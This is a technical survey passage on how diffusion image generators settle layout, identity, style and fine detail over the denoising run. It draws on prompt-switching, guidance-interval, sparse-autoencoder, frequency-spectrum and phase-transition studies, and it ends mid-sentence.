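*eDiff-I* (Balaji, Nah and colleagues, 2022) switched prompts partway through generation in a text-to-image system from Nvidia. When the new prompt applied only to the last 7% of the steps, the picture did not visibly change. When it applied to the last 30%, a lion and honey replaced a lemur and cards, but the picture still showed both prompts' influence. When it applied to the last 60%, it overrode the first prompt. This is a single example without scores, but the system's cross-attention maps fit this pattern. Image positions attended strongly to the prompt's words at high noise and hardly at all at low noise.

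Balaji and colleagues concluded that one network might not be ideal for such different tasks. They first trained a shared denoiser, then copied it and trained each copy further on its own range of noise levels. The final version has three specialists for the 64 × 64 picture, and the one for the highest noise covers only the top 1/512 of the noise levels drawn in training. Under their training distribution, that range works out to s/a above about 9.6, close to the limit of 10 for Choi and colleagues' coarse stage.

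The specialists, including two in the network that enlarges the picture, lowered FID from 7.35 to 6.95. They also raised the number of weights from 6.8 billion to 9.1 billion, although each step used only one specialist and so took no more computation. The improvement is consistent with distinct stages, but some of it may come from the extra weights.

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) used prompt switching to measure systematically when a feature can still be added to an image. They started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", changed it to "a realistic photo of an old person" at each possible step, and used a vision-language model to check whether the finished picture showed an old person. They chose starting noise that did not produce the feature by itself. The study covers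 about 800 combinations of feature and context in five models.

Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter the prompt early. Age and gender could usually wait until the middle of the run, and accessories could wait longest. In SDXL, adding an accessory to the prompt at 0.41 still worked in half of cases, on a scale from 1 at the start of the run to 0 at the end.

The timing also depended on context. A horse in a living room had to enter the prompt earlier than a cat in a living room, and a baby at a bus stop earlier than a baby in a playground. So there is no single point in the run at which a baby is fixed. The more unusual the combination, the more of the run the new prompt seems to need.

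An early switch also changes much of the rest of the picture. Sammani and colleagues used CLIP to measure the similarity between the pictures with and without the switch. The similarity was 0.93 when they switched at the point where 30% of insertions succeed, but 0.77 at the earlier point where 90% succeed. They also tried removing features by switching back to the plainer prompt, but found the results less stable and harder to interpret. A stricter variant of the design, windowed conditioning, supplies the prompt only within a chosen range of noise levels.

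### Guidance for part of the run

Samplers traditionally used the same guidance weight at every step. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) restricted guidance to a middle range of noise levels and searched for the range that gave the best FID on ImageNet. They measure noise by the ratio s/a, and the last column gives the equivalent t on the straight-line schedule.

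| Model | FID, guidance throughout | FID, limited interval | Best interval in s/a | As straight-line t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S (U-Net) | 2.23 | 1.68 | 0.28 to 2.90 | 0.22 to 0.74 |
| EDM2-XXL (U-Net) | 1.81 | 1.40 | 0.19 to 1.61 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| DiT-XL/2 (transformer) | 3.04 | 2.40 | 0.34 to 1.02 | 0.25 to 0.50 |

The score of 1.40 was a record at the time for 512 × 512 pictures. The larger EDM2 model needed guidance at only 6 of its 32 steps.

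Guidance at high noise reduced variety and pushed the pictures towards a few "templates" for each prompt. In SDXL, it simplified the layout and oversaturated the colours. Raising the weight of ordinary guidance moved a paper dachshund's head to a different part of the picture. When guidance acted only at s/a of 5.42 and below (a straight-line t of 0.84), a higher weight sharpened the details and largely kept the composition. Guidance at low noise made little difference. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the interval for SDXL by eye, so 0.84 only roughly marks when guidance stops affecting its composition.

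The best FID intervals show where the benefits of guidance outweigh the loss of variety, not when any feature of the picture is fixed. They also depend on the metric. With a measure based on DINOv2 features instead of FID, the best interval for EDM2-XXL moved up to 0.60–5.00.

Experiments that turned guidance on or off at one step at a time consistently underestimated its harm, apparently because the harm builds up over consecutive steps. Other single-step experiments might underestimate the effects of their interventions for the same reason.

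### Editing concepts in Stable Diffusion stage by stage

The most detailed study of activations over time is by Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders, which Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram had used to compare layers, on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The input h is the list of 1,280 numbers that a cross-attention block adds to the activations at one position. The autoencoder re-describes it with 5,120 units and then tries to rebuild it:

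z = Top-k(ReLU(W_enc·(h − b)))

rebuilt h = W_dec·z + b

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and Top-k keeps only the k largest values (10 or 20 here). The rebuilt list is therefore b plus a weighted sum of at most k columns of W_dec, each of which is one unit's direction in activation space. At the bottleneck, with k = 20 and the prompt switched on, the autoencoders explained only 57% to 63% of the variation in the activations.

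Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for t = 1, 0.5 and 0 in a run of 50 steps. To name the units, they generated images from 40,000 prompts, used existing networks to outline and label the objects, and compared the outlines with the areas where each unit was active. They labeled a unit "apple" if its active area and the apple outlines had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5.

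For 5,000 new prompts, they then used the labels of the most active units at each position to predict where each object in the prompt would appear. At the first step, before the sampler had removed any noise, predictions from the bottleneck had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished pictures. Accuracy rose until the middle of the run and then levelled off. In the paper's example, a picture of men on a dirt track under palm trees, rough positions can be read from the early activations while the estimate of the clean image still shows nothing recognisable.

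An IoU of 0.26 corresponds to a Dice score of about 0.41, so the early prediction is coarse. As with early depth, some of it may come from the prompt alone. For example, a unit that always responds to the top of the picture could be labeled "sky" without containing any information about this run. Tinaz and colleagues found units that respond only to certain corners or edges, whatever the picture shows.

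The interventions are stronger evidence. To put an object in one quarter of the picture, Tinaz and colleagues added the directions of the object's units there and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added one unit's direction at every position. They edited only the bottleneck, during the early (t from 0.6 to 1), middle (0.2 to 0.6) or final (0 to 0.2) stage.

| Result of the edit | Early | Middle | Final |
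|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the requested quarter (chance: 25%) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Picture closer to the target style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average gain in similarity to the style | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Change in the picture (LPIPS) | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

The scores for position cover ten objects and all four quarters of the image. In the middle stage, an attempt to move a large book to the top left turned a teacup there into another book and left the first book where it was. Positions were apparently fixed by then, but the identity of the object in the top left could still change.

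Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style. Middle edits kept the composition and produced a cartoon look or a sandy texture, and final edits changed only fine texture. The success rates for style overstate the effect because any gain in similarity, however small, counts as a success. Final edits therefore have a 78% success rate even though they hardly change the pictures.

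The edits also differed in strength. For position, the strength setting was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. The method scales this setting by the size of the unit activations, so the numbers do not show exactly how much stronger the early edits were. Tinaz and colleagues needed strong early edits because information can bypass the bottleneck through the skip connections, and because guidance also uses an unedited prediction made without the prompt. The middle edits already distorted the pictures, so stronger edits would not necessarily have moved the objects.

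### Position in the starting noise

If layout is partly readable at the first step, some of it may come from the starting noise. Tumanyan and colleagues had already found that early encoder activations depend more on the noise than on the prompt. In *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the noise affects where objects appear. They generated pictures from 20,000 noise samples, each with 25 prompts covering five kinds of object, and located the objects with a detector. For nearly a tenth of the samples, the sports ball appeared in almost the same place in all five pictures whose prompts mentioned one.

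They call the responsible regions *trigger patches*. When they copied one into different noise, an object often appeared at the new location. A freshly drawn patch with the same mean and variance produced an object in 8% of cases, and most of the trigger patches they tested did so more often.

Ban and colleagues also trained a detector to predict the ball's position from the raw noise, without running the generator. Its average precision was 0.325, where 1 is perfect and a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. A detector trained on shuffled labels scored 0.201, mostly because the generator tends to put the ball in certain positions, such as the centre. When the detector also had to predict which of the five objects would appear, average precision fell to 0.091. The noise therefore contains information about where an object will go but little about what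 it will be, which the prompt mostly determines.

The starting noise can conflict with the prompt. Ban and colleagues asked for an object "on the right side" using noise with a strong trigger patch on the left. The object appeared on the right in 35.0% of the pictures and on the left in 32.5%. When the patch was on the right, the object appeared on the right in 63.5% and on the left in 6.3%. Each condition used only one sample of noise, so the exact percentages may not generalise. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) reports that some random seeds, which determine the starting noise, produce the requested number and arrangement of objects much more reliably than others.

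### Schedules, transformers and few-step models

The same step number can correspond to different noise levels. With evenly spaced steps, s/a at the start of step 5 of 15 is about 2.8 on a straight-line schedule and 3.8 in Stable Diffusion v1.4. With the spacings that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used, it is about 6 for SDXL and about 14 for EDM2. The ratio s/a is a better scale than the step number. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues halved or doubled the number of steps in EDM2-S, the best guidance interval stayed the same in s/a.

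Even equal ratios are not fully comparable between models. Latents differ in scale, and the same noise per pixel hides less of a larger picture because the noise averages out over more pixels.

These differences affect the comparison between architectures. Sammani and colleagues report that features are fixed earlier in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX than in Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and PixArt-α. The U-Net cannot explain why features are fixed later in those three models, because PixArt-α is a transformer. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, unlike the other three, were both trained on straight-line paths between noise and image.

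But the schedules could produce some of this gap. Adding an accessory worked half the time at position 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 0.41 in SDXL. If these positions are values of t on each model's own schedule, s/a is almost the same in both, about 1.1 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1.2 in SDXL. If they are fractions of the sampling steps, and the sampler for Stable Diffusion 3.5 takes more of its steps at high noise, the gap remains.

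Tinaz and colleagues did not test transformers, but they expect them to develop similar concepts in a similar order, because they attribute this mainly to the training objective. They suggest that transformers would allow a cleaner test, since edits could not leak through a U-Net's skip connections.

Researchers can time when layout, identity and detail are fixed much less precisely in models that use only a few steps. SDXL Turbo, for example, can make a picture in one step after *distillation*, which trains a model to do in a few steps what normally takes many. Tinaz and colleagues point out that concepts can't be tracked over time in a single-step model. Researchers also can't switch the prompt partway or finish the same half-made picture twice. Layout may still form before detail, but it would have to do so from layer to layer within one pass.

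### Which ordering holds up

Fine detail comes last in every experimental design. In the final part of a run, a new prompt has no visible effect, guidance is largely unnecessary, and edits to the activations change only texture.

There is also fairly good evidence that an object's position settles before its identity. The teacup that became a book and the lemur that became a lion are only single examples, but the noise detector also supports this order, since it could predict objects' positions much better than their kinds. In a text-to-image model, the prompt names the object from the start, so the order describes how long each feature can still be changed, not when the model first has information about it. A separate way to date an object's class, mask and edges is to measure how much information about them each noisy image contains.

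Experiments differ on when style can be changed. Sammani and colleagues found that a new style has to enter the prompt early, while Tinaz and colleagues could change style best in the middle of the run. Both findings could be right if restyling a whole picture takes many steps with a new prompt but fewer with a direct change to the activations. Tinaz and colleagues' early style edits may also have failed because the autoencoder for t = 1 had no good unit for style. They chose units from that autoencoder by matching their labels to those of the style units at t = 0.5.

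## The frequency explanation of coarse-to-fine generation

Fine detail settled last in every timing experiment. Most of this order follows from one fact about photographs and one about noise, and deriving it requires no knowledge of the network.

### Why noise hides fine detail first

A *spatial frequency* is the rate at which brightness rises and falls across a picture. The change from a bright sky to dark ground is about half a cycle over the picture's height, while the slats of a blind might repeat 40 times. The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of such waves and loses no information. The *power* at a frequency is the average squared strength of its waves. In photographs it falls steeply, roughly as a power law:

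P(f) = C·f^(−α)

The exponent α is often close to 2, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, measured α on pictures from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. He averaged the power over all directions and then over the pictures, and got about 2.45. He suspects that man-made objects raised the exponent, because their smooth surfaces and straight edges contain relatively little fine detail.

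The noise in a diffusion model is *white*, meaning that it has the same average power at every frequency. This follows from drawing a separate random number for each pixel. With the noise power set to 1, the straight-line mixture x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε has a signal-to-noise ratio at frequency f of

SNR(f) = (1 − t)²·P(f) / t²

A wave stands out from the noise if this ratio is above 1, in other words if

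P(f) > (t / (1 − t))²

As t rises, the right-hand side grows, and the weakest waves disappear first. In photographs these are the high frequencies. Generation runs the other way, so the low frequencies emerge first. For α = 2, solving for f gives the highest detectable frequency:

f_max = √C · (1 − t) / t

The table assumes that √C is 20 cycles per picture width, which is roughly right for a photograph 256 pixels wide. A picture of that width can hold at most 128 cycles, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. The last column repeats the calculation with Dieleman's exponent and the same cut-off at t = 0.5.

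| Noise level t | f_max for α = 2 | In cycles per picture width | For α = 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11·√C | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | √C | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9·√C | 180 (above the limit) | 120 |

At t = 0.9, only patterns that repeat two or three times across the picture's width are clearly visible through the noise. This fits Choi and colleagues' coarse stage, which covers noise levels above about 0.91. Doubling the picture's width doubles √C, so patterns that repeat more times across the width remain visible at the same t.

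Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022), in *Generative Modelling with Inverse Heat Dissipation*, use this argument to explain why diffusion models work from coarse to fine, and note that another group observed the effect at about the same time. They also built a generator that blurs pictures step by step, adding only a little noise, and learns to reverse the blur. They designed it to work from coarse to fine, whereas an ordinary diffusion model does so as a side effect of white noise.

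### A soft cut-off

The formula for f_max suggests a sharp boundary, but the actual transition is gradual. Suppose that the clean data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and power P(f), and that the waves are independent of one another. The best denoiser is then linear and treats each frequency separately:

x̂_0(f) = (1 − t)·P(f) / ((1 − t)²·P(f) + t²) · x_t(f)

On average, its estimate contains a fraction g of the true wave, where g = SNR / (SNR + 1). For α = 2 this becomes

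g(f) = 1 / (1 + (f / f_max)²)

The estimate keeps 90% of a wave at a third of the cut-off frequency, 50% at the cut-off and 10% at three times the cut-off. With the numbers above and t = 0.5, the share kept falls from 90% at about 7 cycles to 10% at about 60 cycles. Many frequencies are therefore partly resolved at any moment.

Photographs aren't normally distributed, and a random picture with a photograph's power spectrum looks like clouds. A sharp edge appears where waves of many frequencies line up, and the power spectrum doesn't record this alignment. A trained network can learn these alignments and use a visible low frequency to predict where the higher ones belong. The cut-off therefore describes what the noise leaves visible in x_t, but it doesn't strictly limit what the network can infer.

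Dieleman calls the process "approximate spectral autoregression". *Autoregression* means generating something piece by piece, each piece given the earlier ones, as language models do with text. Here the pieces are heavily overlapping frequency bands. He stresses that the relation holds only on average, because the spectrum of a single picture isn't perfectly straight on logarithmic axes and may rise in places. The SNR threshold of 1 is also a choice, and raising it to 4 would halve f_max for α = 2.

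The explanation also depends on the kind of data. Dieleman found that power in recordings of speech and music peaks at around 300 to 400 Hz instead of falling steadily as frequency rises. Noise still hides the weakest frequencies first, but no longer in order from high to low. The power law returned when he converted the recordings to mel-spectrograms, which are pictures of how the strength of different pitches changes over time.

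### Whether the order is necessary

A diffusion model might need to generate low frequencies first, or it might do so only because white noise imposes that order. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, tested this by changing the noise. If the noise has power N(f), the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR(f) = (a² / s²) · P(f) / N(f)

EqualSNR sets N(f) equal to P(f), so P cancels and all frequencies fade together. Generation then starts from a cloudy random pattern instead of static. This is equivalent to rescaling every picture so that all its frequencies have the same power, then adding white noise as usual.

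Falck and colleagues trained U-Nets on three image datasets. For a fair comparison, they paired the noise schedules so that both schedules in a pair had the same SNR, averaged over frequencies, at every step. The table shows FID after 1,000 sampling steps.

| Noise | Small everyday pictures (CIFAR-10, 32 × 32) | Faces (CelebA, 64 × 64) | Churches (LSUN, 128 × 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: white | 17.70 | 8.62 | 23.22 |
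| First pair: EqualSNR | 15.73 | 8.56 | 19.80 |
| Second pair: white | 13.85 | 6.59 | 20.09 |
| Second pair: EqualSNR | 13.63 | 10.37 | 24.05 |

They conclude that EqualSNR performs on par with white noise. This is fair for CIFAR-10 and churches, where the best scores for the two kinds of noise are within 0.3 of each other. But on faces, the best white-noise score is clearly better (6.59 against 8.56). EqualSNR did better with few steps. In the first pair, its FID for churches at 50 steps was 19.42, against 29.36 for white noise.

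EqualSNR also produced more accurate fine detail. Falck and colleagues summarised the highest frequencies of each CIFAR-10 picture in two numbers and trained a simple classifier on them to tell real pictures from generated ones. The classifier was right 62% to 65% of the time for the white-noise model but only about 52% for EqualSNR, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In another test, the models were trained on pictures of a few dozen white dots on black. The white-noise model produced too many dots on average, while EqualSNR produced about the right number.

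Their explanation is that white noise destroys the high frequencies within a few steps, so the sampler has to rebuild them in a few steps too. The standard sampler draws each change from a normal distribution, which is accurate only if the step is small compared with the variation in the signal. In CIFAR-10, the error of this approximation was about 60 times as large for one high frequency as for a low one. With EqualSNR, the two errors were nearly the same. But EqualSNR also used a different training loss, which divides the error at each frequency by that frequency's typical strength, so some of the improvement in fine detail may come from the loss.

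A third kind of noise, FlippedSNR, hid the low frequencies first, so that the model would have to generate from fine to coarse. Falck and colleagues report that it "did not succeed in numerous experiments". They take this as a sign that the usual order matters, but acknowledge that they can't prove such a model is impossible to train.

The two results suggest that low frequencies don't have to come first, but that putting them last makes learning much harder. The evidence covers only the order of frequencies, in small images and with one network design. Nobody tested whether object positions still settled before identities under EqualSNR, as they seem to in ordinary models.

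### Later work on noise and frequency

*Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) makes a theoretical case against white noise, arguing that the low-to-high order makes the relations between frequencies lopsided and contributes to the "airbrushed" look of generated pictures. *Learning What Matters* (2025) tested reshaped noise on CIFAR-10 pictures whose low frequencies had been destroyed. Tilting the noise slightly towards high frequencies lowered FID by an average of 0.3 over three training runs. This is a small gain on artificial data, but it supports the idea that the best noise depends on which frequencies hold the information.

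Other groups keep the coarse-to-fine order and take advantage of it. If the high frequencies are mostly noise early on, there is little reason to work at full resolution then. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) therefore starts at low resolution and increases it as generation proceeds. *Show the Signal, Hide the Noise* (2026) argues that ordinary training wastes some of the network's capacity, because beyond the cut-off the denoiser only learns a mapping that a simple formula could supply.

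### Frequencies in latents

Most current image generators work on latents, so the frequency argument applies to them only if latents have a spectrum similar to that of ordinary pictures. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* reports that power falls rapidly with frequency in the latents of recent image and video models. *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders* (2025) adds that latents have stronger high-frequency components than ordinary pictures. These components become stronger as the latent stores more numbers per cell. They also become stronger with KL regularisation, a common penalty that keeps the latents close to a normal distribution.

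A flatter spectrum brings the frequencies closer together in time. For a general exponent, the cut-off is

f_max = C^(1/α) · ((1 − t) / t)^(2/α)

Between t = 0.9 and t = 0.5, it rises 9-fold for α = 2 but 81-fold for α = 1. *Spectrum Matching* (2026) proposes that latents work best with a spectrum somewhat flatter than a photograph's, provided that low latent frequencies still decode to low frequencies in the picture. This would preserve the coarse-to-fine order.

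*Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) gives direct evidence of this order in latents too. It compares the clean estimate at each step with the finished latent, one frequency band at a time. Low frequencies reach their final values early, while high frequencies develop gradually and are complete only at the end.

Frequencies in a latent differ from frequencies in the picture. In Stable Diffusion, each latent cell covers 8 × 8 pixels, so the finest wave the grid can represent has a period of 16 pixels. The numbers inside each cell have to encode anything finer, such as individual hairs, and when these details appear doesn't follow from the frequency argument.

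High latent frequencies can carry recognisable content as well as detail. *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) separated the low and high frequencies of latents from an autoencoder with very strong compression, then decoded each part. The high-frequency part produced much more of the picture's detail than the low-frequency part, and also more of its recognisable content. A model that generates the low frequencies of such a latent first does not necessarily settle the subject first.

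Spectra may also be a poor guide to how easily a diffusion model can learn a latent. *Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry* (2026) found no steady fall in the spectrum of one autoencoder's latents and warns against relying on spectra alone. However, it computed that spectrum along a list of latent numbers, not across the picture, so the result is only weak evidence about spatial frequency.

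### Measuring when information about a feature appears

Power spectra can't show when a noisy picture reveals its subject or an object's outline. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a measure that works for any feature, including frequency bands. It is based on how much knowing the feature would help a denoiser.

Dividing the mixing formula by the noise strength s gives

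x_γ = √γ·x_0 + ε, where γ = a² / s²

Here γ is the overall signal-to-noise ratio, so it rises during generation. Let m(γ) be the average squared error of the best possible denoiser, summed over the picture, and let m_Y(γ) be the same error for the best denoiser that is also given a feature Y, such as the class "dog". The second error can't be larger than the first, because a denoiser that is given Y doesn't have to use it.

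The derivation uses *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A theorem by Guo, Shamai and Verdú from 2005 links it to the denoising error:

d/dγ I(x_0; x_γ) = ½·m(γ)

The same holds when Y is known:

d/dγ I(x_0; x_γ | Y) = ½·m_Y(γ)

The noisy picture depends on Y only through the clean picture. The information that it holds about Y is therefore the difference between the two quantities:

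I(Y; x_γ) = I(x_0; x_γ) − I(x_0; x_γ | Y)

Taking the derivative gives the *information density*, the rate at which information about Y appears as the noise decreases:

D_Y(γ) = ½·(m(γ) − m_Y(γ))

Suppose that at γ = 0.5 the error is 100 without the class and 96 with it. The density is then 2 per unit of γ. Pan and colleagues plot their results against γ on a logarithmic scale, which means multiplying the density by γ, so this point would have a height of 1. They use trained networks in place of the two ideal denoisers, so any weakness in the networks affects the result.

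Features often share information. For example, a low-frequency blob already suggests where some of the finer edges will be. To avoid counting this twice, they add features one at a time and measure how much each lowers the error beyond the previous ones:

density of feature k = ½·γ·(m_(k−1) − m_k)

Researchers split MNIST's handwritten digits into 17 frequency bands and CIFAR-10 pictures into 12. When they measured each MNIST band separately, the densities overlapped heavily. When they added the bands from low to high, the peaks followed the same order in both datasets, with higher frequencies peaking at lower noise levels. This confirms approximate spectral autoregression in models that work on pixels. However, the bands separate cleanly partly because the method assigns all shared information to the lower band.

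### Coarse frequencies and high-level meaning

"Coarse to fine" can refer to frequency or to meaning, and the two orders don't always match. Horses and zebras have similar outlines and differ mainly in their stripes, so a fairly fine pattern determines the class. But a beach and a forest look different even in a very blurred picture.

Pan and colleagues compared the two kinds of order using pictures from 485 ImageNet classes. They added three features in turn: the class, a mask of the object, and the edges inside the mask, which they found with the standard Canny edge detector. They measured the densities in four representations:

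| What the diffusion model works on | Order of the peaks, from high noise to low |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Mask before class |
| Stable Diffusion's latents | Not the strict order of class, mask, edges |
| VAVAE, latents aligned with a vision network | Class first, then mask and edges overlapping |
| RAE, latents made of DINOv2 features | Class, mask, edges |

In pixel space, the mask contributed information earlier and more strongly than the class. This fits the frequency explanation because a mask is mostly one large shape, while recognising the object may require finer patterns. The result also resembles evidence that an object's position settles before its identity, although most of that evidence comes from models that work on latents.

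For RAE, the peaks were at log γ of −3.75, −2.75 and −1.75. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to t of about 0.87, 0.80 and 0.71 on the straight-line schedule. A much smaller model had peaks at the same three values after enough training. When Pan and colleagues added the mask first, the class still peaked before the mask, so the order in RAE doesn't simply reflect the order of the measurements.

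The result for pixels is less certain. The reported check with the mask first covers only RAE, and each model was trained once. The differences in error were also small: 0.0540 with the class, 0.0518 with the mask added and 0.0516 with the edges added. Elsewhere the paper gives about 0.0537 as the best loss at the mask stage, which would mean that most of the improvement came from the edges. The paper also reports that the conclusions can depend on whether training starts from a pretrained model or from random weights.

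The representations with a clearer order from class to edges were also faster to train. After up to 200 passes through the data, the best FID was 78.5 for pixels, 30.8 for Stable Diffusion's latents, 21.2 for VAVAE and 8.4 for RAE. Pan and colleagues do not claim that the order caused the faster training. The two fastest representations, VAVAE and RAE, draw on networks already trained to recognise image content, which could explain both the early class information and the faster training.

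In all four cases, the noise hides whatever is weakest in the numbers the model works on. In pixels, the small details are weakest. In DINOv2 features, differences between classes may be among the strongest signals, which would let them survive heavy noise even when they depend on something as fine as stripes. Frequency therefore explains why a model that works on pixels generates large shapes before small ones, but not when what those shapes depict becomes fixed. The explanation also predicts gradual change, so it can't account for an image's class becoming fixed suddenly.

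## Phase transitions and critical windows in denoising

An image's class can become fixed suddenly, which physicists who study diffusion models compare to a *phase transition*, an abrupt change in the state of a whole system, such as water freezing. The simplest example has only two kinds of picture and needs no neural network.

### A choice between two clusters

Suppose half of a dataset forms a round cluster centred on a picture m, and the other half forms one centred on its negative, −m. Within each cluster, every pixel varies independently with variance 1. If the pictures have 400 pixels and m equals 1 at every pixel, one cluster is bright, the other is dark, and the squared length |m|² is 400.

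Theorists often write the forward process with a different clock, τ:

x_t = e^(−τ)·x_0 + √(1 − e^(−2τ))·ε

The clean image is at τ = 0, and τ grows without limit towards pure noise. Adding noise moves the cluster centres to ±e^(−τ)·m and leaves the variance at 1, because e^(−2τ) + (1 − e^(−2τ)) = 1. The probability density of noisy pictures is therefore proportional to

exp(−½·|x − e^(−τ)·m|²) + exp(−½·|x + e^(−τ)·m|²)

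Expanding the squares and taking the logarithm gives

ln p(x) = −½·|x|² + ln cosh(e^(−τ)·m·x) + constant

and the gradient of this is the score:

score = −x + e^(−τ)·m·tanh(e^(−τ)·m·x)

Let u be the position on the line through the two centres, with 0 at the midpoint, and let μ = e^(−τ)·|m| be the distance from the midpoint to each centre. Along this line the score is −u + μ·tanh(μu), which is approximately (μ² − 1)·u near the midpoint.

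If −ln p is a landscape with probable pictures in the valleys, the score points downhill. For μ below 1, it points back to the middle, so there is one valley. For μ above 1, it points away from the middle, which has become a ridge with a valley on either side. The change happens at μ = 1, or

τ = ½·ln|m|²

For |m|² = 400, τ is about 3.0. (If each cluster shrinks to a single point, the result is ½·ln(|m|² + 1), which is almost the same when |m| is large.)

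The formula s/a = √(e^(2τ) − 1) converts τ to other schedules. At τ = 3.0 the noise is about 20 times as strong as the image, which corresponds to a t of 0.95 on the straight-line schedule and 0.77 on Ho's. No single pixel reveals much, but adding up all 400 pixels multiplies the signal by 400 and the noise by only 20, so the sum is just strong enough to indicate the cluster.

The last column of the table comes from a formula in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024). The formula gives the chance that two runs end in the same cluster when they continue from the same noisy picture with different fresh noise.

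| τ | Straight-line t | μ | Valleys | Two endings agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.37 | One | 56% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | About to split | 77% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.71 | Two | Over 99% |

Even here, the choice takes about two units of τ. If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, a picture can still cross the middle until the ridge between the clusters is too high. A deterministic sampler moves the picture in the direction x + score, which here equals e^(−τ)·m·tanh(e^(−τ)·m·x). That movement never changes the sign of m·x, so the starting noise alone determines the cluster. Ban and colleagues similarly found that the starting noise influences where objects appear.

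### Symmetry breaking in trained networks

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed a similar case with just two data points, at −1 and 1. The problem is symmetric between the two points, but each run has to end at one of them. Physicists call this *spontaneous symmetry breaking*. It also happens when a cooling magnet becomes magnetised in one direction, although no direction is preferred.

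In Raya and Ambrogioni's analysis, the middle becomes unstable when the surviving fraction of the image, a, reaches 0.644. Before that, the process pulls random fluctuations back to the middle. Well after it, fluctuations fade towards the nearest data point. The process amplifies fluctuations only near the critical time, so a small random push can decide the outcome then. They also proved that some direction must become unstable for any finite dataset whose points average to zero and are equally far from the origin.

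If nothing important happens before the critical time, a sampler should be able to skip the early steps. Raya and Ambrogioni tested this on five image datasets by starting generation from ordinary random noise at lower noise levels. FID stayed roughly constant up to a point and then got sharply worse. They then replaced the random noise with samples from a normal distribution that had the mean and covariance of the noisy training images. For small CelebA faces generated in five steps, this lowered FID from 48.38 to 31.24.

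These results show that noisy images are close to normally distributed early on, which would also be true if structure appeared gradually. More direct evidence comes from the score between pairs of generated images. Along a path between two images, the landscape implied by the score had one valley at first and later two. A ridge will eventually form between any two distinct images to which a model assigns high probability, so when the valley splits is more informative than the fact that it does. The split came considerably later than the point where FID got worse, and Raya and Ambrogioni take this as a sign that different choices happen at different times.

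### When classes separate and samples collapse

Biroli and colleagues extended the calculation to real data. They assume two classes that differ mainly along one direction, the principal component of the data, whose variance is Λ. The classes separate, an event they call *speciation*, when the noise no longer hides this direction:

Λ·e^(−2τ) = 1, or τ = ½·ln Λ

For the two clusters above, Λ is 401, so the rule gives almost the same answer. To test the rule, they trained U-Nets on pairs of classes, such as pandas and seashores. They stopped runs partway, finished each one twice from that point, and used a classifier to check whether the two final images belonged to the same class.

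| Dataset | Λ | Predicted τ | As straight-line t |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 pixels | 3.05 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| MNIST | 7.66 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 12.11 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.72 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| LSUN | 60.52 | 2.05 | 0.89 |

Doubling the width of the ImageNet images quadruples both the number of pixels and Λ, so the model should separate the classes at a higher noise level. In all five datasets, agreement between endings rose from 50% well before the predicted time to nearly 100% well after it.

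The predicted times therefore seem about right, but the test gives less evidence about how sudden the separation is. In theory, the separation always takes about the same stretch of τ, so it takes up a smaller fraction of the predicted τ when that τ is larger. With τ measured as a fraction of the predicted time, the curve for LSUN should be more than three times as steep as the one for the smallest ImageNet pictures, but Biroli and colleagues report that the rescaled curves look remarkably similar. The theory assumes a large Λ, and 3.05 is not large, which may explain some of the mismatch.

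Their second transition, *collapse*, comes later in generation. It assumes that the network has learned the exact score of its n training images, without generalising beyond them. That score eventually pulls every sample onto one of these images. For round clusters with variance σ² in d dimensions, collapse begins at

τ = ½·ln(1 + σ² / (n^(2/d) − 1))

With 400 pixels, variance 1 and 20,000 training images, collapse occurs at about τ = 1.5. Postponing it to τ = 0.1 would take roughly 10^148 images. Practical generators avoid collapse because the score they learn is smoother than the exact one. To observe collapse, Biroli and colleagues had to train on only 200 LSUN images or 2,000 ImageNet images.

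A smoother score can cause a different problem during speciation. It might leave each picture realistic but produce the classes in the wrong proportions, for example too many pandas and too few seashores.

### The critical-window theorem

Biroli and colleagues rely on approximations that become exact only as the number of dimensions grows. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) prove a result for finite dimensions, assuming a perfect score function and data made up of several groups, each with a single peak and tails that fall off at least as fast as a normal distribution's.

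Take brown cats as the starting group and all cats as the target group. Add noise to pictures of brown cats for a time τ, then denoise them. Two noise levels matter:

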